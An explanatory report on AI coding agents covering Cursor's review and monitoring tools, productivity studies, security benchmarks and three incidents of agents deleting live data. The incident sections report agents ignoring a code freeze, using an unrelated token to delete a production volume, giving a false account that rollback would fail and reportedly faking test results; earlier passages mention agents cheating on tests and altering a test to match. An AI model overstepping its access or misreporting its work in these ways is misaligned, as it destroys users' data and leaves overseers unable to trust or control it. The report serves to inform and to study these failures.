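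Cursor would need code whose bugs people had already found to measure missed bugs. It has such a collection, BugBench, but Kaplan gives no scores for it. It is also unclear whether Bugbot improved between January and June. Kaplan's average for January was 0.7 bugs per review, higher than the June figure, but the drop may be because Cursor changed how it counts bugs or because the pull requests contained fewer of them.

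By default, Bugbot, Cursor's tool for checking pull requests, can't block a merge. According to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation, a team can require a Bugbot check on every pull request, but the result is "neutral" when Bugbot finds bugs, which doesn't block the merge. The result is also neutral if Bugbot fails with an error, so a developer has to look further to find out which happened. Teams that want unresolved bugs to block a merge need a separate setting, which may not be available to every organisation.

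An agent can't weaken Bugbot's review by changing the settings file in its own pull request, because Bugbot reads the copy in the branch that the pull request will merge into. Human authors, however, can set Bugbot to review their own changes only when asked, and this personal setting overrides the team's.

Bugbot can also start a cloud agent to fix the bugs it finds. Cursor recommends that the agent put its fixes on a new branch, a separate line of work that the author can accept or ignore. If a team lets the agent change the pull request directly, Cursor limits it to three attempts to prevent an endless loop of reviews and fixes.

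Security Review looks only for flaws that an attacker could exploit. It traces how a user's input enters and moves through the program. For example, if the studio's site puts search text directly into a database command, a customer could type a command that deletes bookings. This attack is known as injection. The tool also looks for missing permission checks, passwords in the code, and outside libraries with known flaws. In its April 2026 beta, Cursor added checks for risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and code that lets an agent's tools run without approval.

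Older security scanners mostly match patterns. In its launch post, reproduced in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), Cursor argues that they flag every piece of text joined to a database command but miss a permission check that stopped running after somebody reorganised the code. A missing check like that would let the studio's customers cancel each other's classes. Each finding from Security Review includes a severity, the attack route and a proposed fix. A developer can dismiss a finding by giving a reason.

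Cursor gave its internal security review agent more power in stages. At first, the agent sent its findings to the security team's private chat channel. Once the team was confident that the findings were genuine, Cursor let the agent comment on pull requests, and later let it block merges. The company reports that over two months the agent checked thousands of pull requests and kept hundreds of problems out of production. Other teams could benefit from following the same order, because a false alarm in a private channel wastes a few minutes, while one that blocks a merge can delay a release.

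A person or an automated system still has to approve each change, and at Cursor a risk score helps decide which. Routine changes that pass their checks can merge automatically, while riskier ones go to a suitable human reviewer. Gilhuly estimated that 30 to 40% of pull requests in what Arize calls Cursor's ecosystem merge without human review. Since 20 October, customers have been able to build a similar system with Cursor's Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing their own agents. One suggested use is an agent that assesses each change and approves those that meet the team's policy.

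### From the merge to the live site

In many teams, merging a change starts its release, so if nobody reviewed the change, monitoring is people's first chance to notice a fault. In *Firetiger joins Cursor*, Prades argues that a coding agent should be able to find out how its changes behave once customers use them, and that the systems for writing and monitoring software are still mostly separate. Firetiger made agents that monitor live software. Cursor took on its team and rebuilt its monitoring product as Rollouts, which launched on 23 September 2026.

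When the pull request opens, Rollouts reads the changed code and posts a monitoring plan as a comment. The plan lists the risks, the change's expected effect, the signals to check, and any data the site should record but doesn't. For the cancellation button, the expected effect might be more refunds but no increase in failed payments, and the missing data might be a record of refused cancellations.

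The developer can edit the plan, and Rollouts then uses the edited version. Editing is worth the time because Rollouts infers the change's purpose largely from the code. If a typo lets customers cancel up to two minutes before class, the plan may treat a surge in late cancellations as the intended effect.

Each time the deployment system releases the change, it notifies Rollouts, which follows the plan. Rollouts examines logs (records of individual events), metrics (measurements such as errors per minute) and traces (records of a request's path through the system), and compares them with the period before the release. Cursor has it assess each environment separately because a change can work in staging and fail in production. The studio's refund button, for instance, would pass every trial in staging but fail for customers if the staging payment key could issue refunds and the production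 key could only read payments.

Rollouts gives one of three verdicts for each environment: verified healthy, regression detected or inconclusive. A regression is something that works worse than it did before the change. Inconclusive verdicts should be common on a site with little traffic. Suppose the button fails for the one customer in 20 who paid in cash, and the studio gets ten cancellations a day. The chance that the first day passes without a failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of seeing no failure drops below 5% only after 59 cancellations, which would take nearly six days. A site with 1,000 cancellations an hour would reach 59 in less than four minutes. Cursor's launch announcements don't give how long Rollouts waits before it calls a change healthy, or what share of its verdicts are wrong.

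A monitoring tool can also create its own traffic instead of waiting for customers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a comparable tool called Bits Release. In the company's example, a furniture shop has added an AI shopping assistant, and Bits Release talks to it as a shopper would to check whether it recommends useful products. The tool also checks whether real shoppers are still getting from the catalogue to the checkout. In the studio's case, a test cancellation by a made-up customer who paid in cash would reveal the bug on the first day.

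If Rollouts finds a regression, it tells the author which change probably caused it. The team can also set it to pause a gradual release, ask a cloud agent for a fix, or open a pull request that undoes the change. At launch, Cursor said that Rollouts "does not merge or roll back on its own today". Releasebot's copy of the release notes, which runs to 6 November, shows no change to that limit. Cursor plans to let the tool raise or lower the share of visitors who get a new feature.

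Other products already roll back automatically. CircleCI, whose software runs pipelines, offers a feature that returns the site to its last healthy release when a new one fails its checks. The team sets the failure criteria and the length of the test period in advance. Automatic rollback saves time when payments are failing every minute, but a false alarm will undo a good release. Reverting the code, whether manually or automatically, doesn't recover money that the site has already refunded twice.

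### One platform instead of several

A team must connect Rollouts to its repository, deployment system and monitoring service before using it. The studio's owner doesn't have to set up these connections because Replit hosts everything itself. When the owner publishes the app, Replit puts the current version on its live servers. Later edits reach customers only when the owner publishes again. Replit also keeps development data separate from live data.

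The owner is often the only person who can hold back a release, and decides mainly from a summary and a video made by the agent that built the app. An owner who understands the business can still find faults that a programmer would miss, such as a refund policy that the business never had.

In November 2026 Cursor added a way to turn a description into a small live app, much as Replit does. A cloud agent builds the app, sets up a database and a login, and arranges the hosting. Ordinary programs and an agent then check for common security mistakes, such as exposed passwords. The app goes live only after it passes and the user chooses to publish it, though a team's administrators can overrule a failed check. They can also take any app offline. Teams can share these apps only with colleagues who log in through Cursor, while people on individual plans can open theirs to the public.

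### From bug report to released fix

So far, a person has started each of the studio's jobs. Like the coordinator in a Project, Cursor's automations, introduced in March 2026, can start work without a prompt. *Build agents that run automatically*, by Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, lists schedules, chat messages, merged pull requests and alerts about failing systems among the possible triggers. A finished pipeline run can also start an agent, so a team can send every failed build straight to one. Some teams at Cursor start particular jobs by adding an emoji to a message. According to Cursor's *Automations*, these agents can keep a memory of earlier runs and use it in later ones.

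An agent that is already working can also pause and wait for an event. It might open a pull request, end its turn, and start again when a reviewer comments or a test fails. It can wait for up to 180 days. A developer can tell it to ask for approval in a chat channel before continuing, but this safeguard depends on the agent following the instruction. A GitHub rule that requires a person's approval before a merge applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

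Nelle and Robbins wrote in February that Cursor was working towards agents that merge changes, manage releases and monitor production. Most of the parts needed for this now exist. Suppose the studio's server uses the wrong time zone, so the site rejects cancellations it should allow, and customers complain. The table shows how a team could set up the tools to deal with the complaint.

| Stage | What happens automatically | Evidence | Who can stop it |
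|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A message in the bug channel starts a cloud agent | The message and the agent's conversation | Whoever manages the automation |
| Fix | The agent reproduces the fault, corrects the code and tries it in a browser | Test results and a video | A developer who takes over the agent's computer |
| Pipeline | The tests run again, and the agent repairs failures | A pass or fail for each test | A developer, with a comment or a commit |
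| Review | Bugbot and Security Review comment, and an agent fixes what they find | Comments on the code, some with a severity and a proposed fix | A reviewer, or the bots if the team lets them block merges |
| Approval | Another agent approves the change as low-risk, and it merges | The recorded approval | The person responsible for the code, if the policy requires one |
| Release | The pipeline releases to staging and then to production | A record of each release | Whoever controls the pipeline |
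| Monitoring | Rollouts compares the site with its earlier state | A verdict for each environment | The author, who can refuse a proposed revert |

If Rollouts finds a regression, it can pass the problem to a cloud agent, and the process starts again from the second row. Once a team has chosen these settings, a fix could reach customers without further human decisions. The limit on Rollouts wouldn't prevent this because it applies only to that tool. A team that lets another agent approve low-risk changes could also let it approve reverts.

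The weak point in such a loop is the original complaint, which may be wrong. Suppose a customer reports that the site wouldn't let her cancel 90 minutes before class. The site was working correctly, because the studio requires two hours' notice, but an agent that treats the message as a bug report might remove the limit and change the test to match. Its video would show a successful cancellation. Bugbot might find no error in the code, and Rollouts might count the extra cancellations as the intended effect. The studio's owner would see the mistake at once, but the process doesn't require anyone to ask the owner.

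A team at Cursor has built a partial remedy, an agent called kb-reviewer that compares every pull request in the company's main codebase with a collection of lessons from past work. When a change contradicts a lesson, the agent flags the change and cites the relevant note. The team built it in about a day with the Agent SDK. A similar agent could protect the studio's two-hour limit, but only if someone had written the rule down.

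## Do these tools speed up development, and is the resulting code sound?

In studies, the effect of agents on software development ranges from a 19% slowdown to almost triple the output. Some of that range comes from improvements in the models, and some from differences in what researchers measure. Four of these measures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | In the case of the studio's cancellation button | Weakness as evidence |
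|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The share of set tasks, such as adding a button like this one, that a model completes | The tasks may be tidier than real work, and agents sometimes cheat on the tests |
| Code produced | The lines and commits the agent writes | The same button can take 40 lines or 400 |
| Changes merged | The pull request becomes part of the main code | One job can become three pull requests, and a merged change can be wrong |
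| Working software delivered | Customers cancel classes and get the right refund | It is hard to observe, so researchers mostly count releases or app downloads instead |

An agent can raise any count of output without doing more useful work, so some researchers fix the task in advance and measure how long it takes.

### Timed trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial from February to June 2025 for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real jobs that their open-source projects needed, 246 in all, which took two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for a given job. With AI allowed, they could pick any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7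 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so that a negative number means AI saved time. The result was +19%. A job that would take 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI.

The developers had forecast a time saving of 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The models in this trial are long out of date, so its 19% figure no longer describes current tools. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still relevant, because many claims about agents come from developers' own estimates.

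Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Someone who has known a codebase that long can often go straight to the right function, so an agent's search saves little time. A newcomer to the same code might have had a very different result.

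The trial's results also depended on which jobs the developers chose to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back jobs that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to describe neatly.

That problem got much worse when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. METR (2026) included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

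METR calls these results an unreliable signal. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take two hours by hand and 1.8 with an agent, plus two tasks like the ones he avoided. If he submits only the ordinary ones, METR's formula gives

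14.4 / 16 − 1 = −10%.

With all ten tasks, it gives

18.4 / 56 − 1 = −67%.

The larger figure may overstate the time saved, though. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either of those tasks, the agent let him do two extra jobs that he had valued at less than 20 hours each, rather than saving him 36 hours. In a later survey, METR (2026) asks separately about speed and the value of the work, but warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

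The second trial had other faults that are harder to quantify. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then didn't know how much time to record for either task. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part.

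A smaller experiment compared an agent with code completion. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI gave realistic tasks to 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people, though All Hands AI makes OpenHands and so had an interest in the outcome.

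### What happens to a project's code

A timed trial ends when the task does, so it can't show whether the new code makes later work harder. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) followed whole projects for at least six months after each adopted Cursor. They found 806 open-source repositories that contained a Cursor settings file and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. These dates ranged from January 2024 to March 2025. The researchers then picked 1,380 similar repositories without a Cursor settings file.

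The study's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the Cursor group. If Cursor projects went from 100 to 150 commits a month while similar projects went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect would be 30 commits a month, not 50. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

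| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Activity rose sharply but briefly, which the averages don't show. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. Both gains had disappeared by the third month, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

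Complexity here is a score for how hard a person would find the code to follow. A version of the studio's refund function that checks whether the class is more than two hours away and then returns the payment scores low. A version that nests the check for cash inside the check for late cancellation, and both inside a check for gift cards, scores higher even if it gives the same refunds. A developer who later adds a student discount must first work through all the nested checks.

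Much of the deterioration came from the larger volume of code. After He and colleagues accounted for code growth, Cursor had no separate effect on the number of warnings. But complexity was still about 9% higher in Cursor projects than in others of similar size and growth rate, which suggests that the agent's code was itself harder to follow.

The researchers also estimated how much added complexity slows a project down. In their model, other things being equal, the number of lines a project adds in a month is proportional to the previous month's complexity raised to the power −0.718. A 41.6% rise in complexity would therefore cut the lines added by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 ≈ 0.78). That drop is too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared, since complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's boost entirely.

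He et al. suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor after the initial excitement. Their data offer some support, since output stayed higher in months when a project was still editing its Cursor settings. But developers may be more likely to edit those settings when they are busy, so the causation could be reversed.

The settings file is weak evidence throughout, because it shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much they used it or which model they chose. The typical project was also small, with a median of three contributors, and probably had less review than a company would require. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period. The pattern was much the same among projects that adopted Cursor before and after that change, but all of them used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the effect on complexity may well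 be smaller today.

### More merged changes

A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found better results for companies. The study, which Schulz describes in Cursor's own account, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, compared organisations that already used Cursor when the agent became its default with organisations that didn't use Cursor. The Cursor group's rate of merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to the trend in the other group.

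The average number of lines and files in a merged pull request hardly changed, so splitting work into smaller pieces probably doesn't explain that figure. Developers did not undo significantly more of the merged changes, and the share of work that was bug fixes fell slightly. These results are reassuring about quality over a short period, but they don't capture the slower harm that He and colleagues measured, because developers don't revert a change just for being slightly too complicated.

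According to LeadDev, the 39% estimate comes from comparing only 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that didn't, although the full study covered tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations. If two of those eight had a hiring freeze that spring, the estimate could be far off. Companies that buy a new tool early may also already be growing fast.

Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period in which much better models appeared. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that the average user sent 44% more messages to the agent by the end. Messages about complex work rose by 68%, and those about simple work by 22%. Requests for documentation and code review grew much faster than requests about the look of a page, perhaps because a larger body of code needs more explaining and checking. These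 figures measure use of the product, and message counts also rise when developers have to correct an agent's mistakes.

The share of conversations that lead to a merged change is a more useful figure. In June 2026, Cursor found that about a third of cloud-agent conversations opened a pull request when the user sent only one message, compared with more than four in five when the user sent 12 or more. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from the one-message conversations and 59% of those from the longer ones. That means about 22 of every 100 one-message conversations ended in a merged change, compared with at least 47 of every 100 longer ones.

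Cursor concludes that a few more messages help a lot, but short conversations yield more merged changes per message. A hundred one-message conversations take 100 messages and produce 22 merged changes. A hundred long ones take at least 1,200 messages and, at their merge rate, produce at most 59 merged changes, or no more than five per 100 messages. Neither calculation proves that longer conversations cause success or failure, because people probably keep going when the job is hard and they badly want the result, and give up early on things they were only trying out.

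The merge rate is higher on public GitHub. Amplifying's *Cursor* counts 858,450 pull requests with Cursor's mark over eight weeks from late August 2026, and developers merged 623,752 of them (72.7%). The higher rate needn't mean better code, because many public projects belong to one person, who can merge an agent's work without asking anyone. Amplifying warns that a merge doesn't establish that the code is correct. In a sample of merged pull requests, 55.8% changed at least one test file. The rest may have relied on existing tests or made changes that needed none, such as documentation edits.

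Sarkar's 39% gain and METR's 19% loss can both be right, even for the same developer. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 71 with an agent, but the developer spends 25 of those 71 minutes on other work while the agent runs. The job takes longer to finish but needs only 46 minutes of her attention, so she can complete about 30% more jobs in a week. The studies also covered different people. METR's developers were experts on large, old projects with strict standards, while Sarkar's included ordinary company staff. He et al. studied volunteers, who can stop using a tool as soon as it annoys them.

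### From merged changes to released software

A team can merge many more changes without its customers noticing a difference. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages of their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows developers' average output after they had adopted all three types of tool (code completion, an agent that works alongside the developer, and a cloud agent), as a multiple of what it would have been without these tools.

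| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each later stage, from 17 times as much code to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work being the weak link, since people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release, and they can't do that 17 times as fast.

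They describe the link between AI's output and human effort with a standard formula from economics, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution expresses how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, if both inputs start at 1 and count equally (an assumption made here to keep the sums simple), the formula becomes

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

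If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. It rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code, and by only 26% with an unlimited amount. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. On these numbers, a team that already has more agent-written code than it can check would gain almost nothing from a faster agent but a good deal from faster checking.

The estimates depend on the comparison with the year before. Developers may also start using an agent just as they begin a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to programming tools that don't use AI. They can't measure the quality of a release from their data, and a release that corrects one typo counts the same as one that adds a new refund system.

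The same researchers examined whether the extra software reached users through Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown on any of the four. A larger share of new apps also never attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

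These figures leave out a lot of useful software that isn't in an app store, such as the studio's booking site and the internal programs that companies write for their own staff. An owner who could never have afforded a programmer benefits from being able to build a working site in a weekend, and download counts don't measure that benefit.

### Current models on real work

Nearly all the studies of developers cover tools from early 2026 or earlier. For newer models, the best evidence comes from tests on realistic work. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do and grades the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of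 the requirements on average.

In November, Epoch tested their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in this round met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so a company choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed the difference. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when an agent has to judge whether its own code is finished.

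Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count a score of 65% as failure because Epoch would reject the work or send it back, and a person has to find each mistake before anyone can fix it. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. The program ran without crashing, so only a reader who understood the experiment would have noticed the error.

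Most of Epoch's tasks aren't programming, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can already do tends to raise their failure rate on the test, so the results understate how much of the whole job a model can do. They are still good evidence that a person has to check the harder work.

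Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test closer to company programming. It uses private code licensed from real companies, so the solutions aren't on the public internet for models to learn. The tasks include getting bills right, calculating tax and moving customers between systems. In September 2026 the best of eight combinations of model and harness, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The total of 640 runs works out to eight attempts per task for each combination, so Fable succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts. With only ten tasks, a single easy or difficult one can move the score by up to ten points, and Anthropic has since replaced the model. Even so, the result is far below the success rate a company would need before letting an agent change its billing without a check.

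### Code that works but isn't safe

Tests of whether software works usually check that authorized users can do what they are supposed to do. Security also depends on preventing people from doing things they shouldn't, which can fail in many more ways.

Suppose the yoga studio asks its agent for a page where customers can view a booking, including their phone number and any injuries the teacher should know about. The agent writes this function for the server:

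```js
app.get("/bookings/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const booking = await db.bookings.findOne({ id: req.params.id });
  if (!booking) return res.sendStatus(404);
  res.json(booking);
});
```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, looks up the booking by the number in the web address, and returns it. If there is no such booking, it returns error code 404 ("not found"). The agent then writes three tests, which all pass. They run every line of the function, so a test coverage report would show 100%.

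| Request | Result | Did the agent test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor who hasn't logged in asks for booking 1042 | Refused | Yes |
| Ana, who made booking 1042, asks for it | Ana's booking | Yes |
| Ana asks for a booking that doesn't exist | Not found | Yes |
| Ben, another customer, asks for booking 1042 | Ana's booking, with her phone number and injuries | No |

The code never checks whose booking it is. Ben only has to change the number in the address, and a short program could go through every number and copy the records of all the studio's customers. The repair is one condition in the search:

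```js
const booking = await db.bookings.findOne({
  id: req.params.id,
  customerId: req.user.id
});
```

Ben now gets "not found". A fourth test, in which Ben logs in and asks for Ana's booking, would have caught the fault. It would also catch the fault if an agent later removed the condition while tidying the code. Staff would need a separate rule, since a teacher has to see the bookings for her own class.

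Most of the measures in the studies above would miss this fault. The pull request would merge and count towards the 39%. Nobody would revert it, because Ana sees her booking and has no reason to complain. The automatic checker that He and colleagues used counts security problems together with reliability and style warnings, so the 30% rise can't show whether the code became less secure. A scanner that only matches patterns would probably miss the fault too.

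Researchers can find such faults by scoring function and security separately. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Songwen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 feature requests from open-source projects. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether an attacker can exploit it. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure, so about five in six of the working solutions were vulnerable. Adding hints about the likely weakness to the request didn't solve the problem.

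Those numbers don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests where a human programmer had already introduced a vulnerability. The human score on the same tasks would be close to zero. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate that of a model from late 2026. The method of scoring security separately still applies to newer models, since a single score for working code would have hidden most of the failures.

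App builders add a further risk, because their users often can't read the code. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported on a scan of 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a rival of Replit. In 170 of them, about one in ten, anyone could access users' information, such as names, email addresses and financial details. The apps let the visitor's browser query the database directly, and the database lacked proper rules on who could read which rows. This is the same mistake as in the studio's booking page, but at the database level. The exposed data was real, though the people who ran the scan worked for Replit and so had a commercial reason to look for faults in Lovable's apps.

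The studio's owner can check for the simplest form of this fault without reading any code. She makes two customer accounts, books a class with one, copies the address of the booking page, and opens it while logged in as the other. If the booking appears, the site isn't ready to publish. If it doesn't, that page is probably sound, but the database may still return data to anyone who queries it directly, as happened with the Lovable apps. Checking that takes a security test or someone who can write the query.

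## How have agents come to delete live data?

The flawed booking page would expose the studio's customer records but not delete them. An agent that can reach a live database can also delete its data, even when there is no attacker and nobody has asked it to. Two such cases are public in enough detail to reconstruct. In each, the person who lost the data gave the first account, and parts of it later turned out to be wrong.

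### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about his progress on X. The agent used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The timeline below is based mainly on two reports of his posts and Replit's answers, by Beatrice Nolan for Fortune and by the technology site The Stack.

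| When | What happened | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | Lemkin declares a "code and action freeze", so the agent should change nothing without his approval | Lemkin's account; he didn't publish his full instructions |
| By 18 July | The agent deletes records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies | Replit confirmed that its agent deleted production data; the numbers rest on Lemkin's account |
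| Soon afterwards | The agent tells Lemkin that a rollback won't work | The statement was false, as Lemkin found when he recovered the data |
| Around that weekend | Replit starts to separate development databases from live ones | Replit's announcement |
| By 23 July | Replit announces better rollback and promises a mode in which the agent only plans and chats | Replit's announcement |

A code freeze is a period in which a team makes no changes to its live system. Many companies enforce one by having the pipeline block all releases until the freeze ends. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to complaints about ignored freezes by promising the planning mode, which suggests that users had no way to lock a project. He called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that an agent working in development had reached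 the production database.

The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly invented data and produced false test results. Masad doesn't address either claim in his quoted replies.

The agent's statement about recovery could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had acted on it. Replit's documentation already explained that restoring a checkpoint also undoes database changes, as The Stack points out. The engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. He probably meant that the loss wasn't final, since Masad had confirmed the deletion itself.

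### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The day after the deletion, its founder, Jer Crane, posted his account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blamed both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted his database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The database was on a volume, a storage space that Railway rents to its customers.

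| When | What happened | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, works on a routine task in staging and finds that a credential doesn't match | Crane's account only |
| Minutes or seconds later | The agent finds a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task | Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine |
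| Nine seconds, by Crane's count | One request deletes the production volume, and its backups disappear | Both confirm the request; Railway later corrected the account of the backups |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental companies open without the last three months of bookings | Crane's account only |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data | Crane's account; some of the press turned this into a 30-hour outage |
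| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Both confirm it |
| By 1 May | Railway makes deletions like this one reversible for 48 hours | Railway's announcement |

Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and he quoted a line from Railway's documentation as evidence. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. The agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. So the agent had not destroyed every copy in nine seconds, but Crane couldn't have known that, and it was more than a day before Railway could tell him.

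The two accounts also differ on the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for his services and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious and that Crane's token had access to the whole account. Crane still has a point, because these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's addresses would have needed access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

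Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds. The agent instead used the API, the interface through which programs send requests, which deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the company has since given the API the same 48-hour delay.

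Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" because the company had "evals", tests of how an AI system behaves. The tests Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own assistant, so they could not have stopped another company's agent from sending a request straight to the API.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his post, the customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both put the outage at more than 30 hours, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives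 a measured length. Part of the service probably returned in less than 30 hours, while the missing bookings took until Monday to recover.

Another early account, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), gives the wrong date for the deletion and predicts that recovery will take weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented by the time Railway restored the data.

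### Amazon and Kiro

Lemkin was experimenting and Crane runs a small company, but incidents involving coding agents can happen at large companies too. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption involving its own coding agent, Kiro. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

GeekWire reports both accounts of the interruption. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro make changes when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the systems on which the service ran. In a published reply, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said the fault affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon also argued that any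 developer tool or manual change could cause the same problem. In a comment that Gizmodo quotes from the Financial Times report, the company called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

In its reply, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it didn't mention the 13 hours. Both accounts could be right, since Amazon described why the agent was able to do what the newspaper's sources said it did. Nobody has reported that customers lost data.

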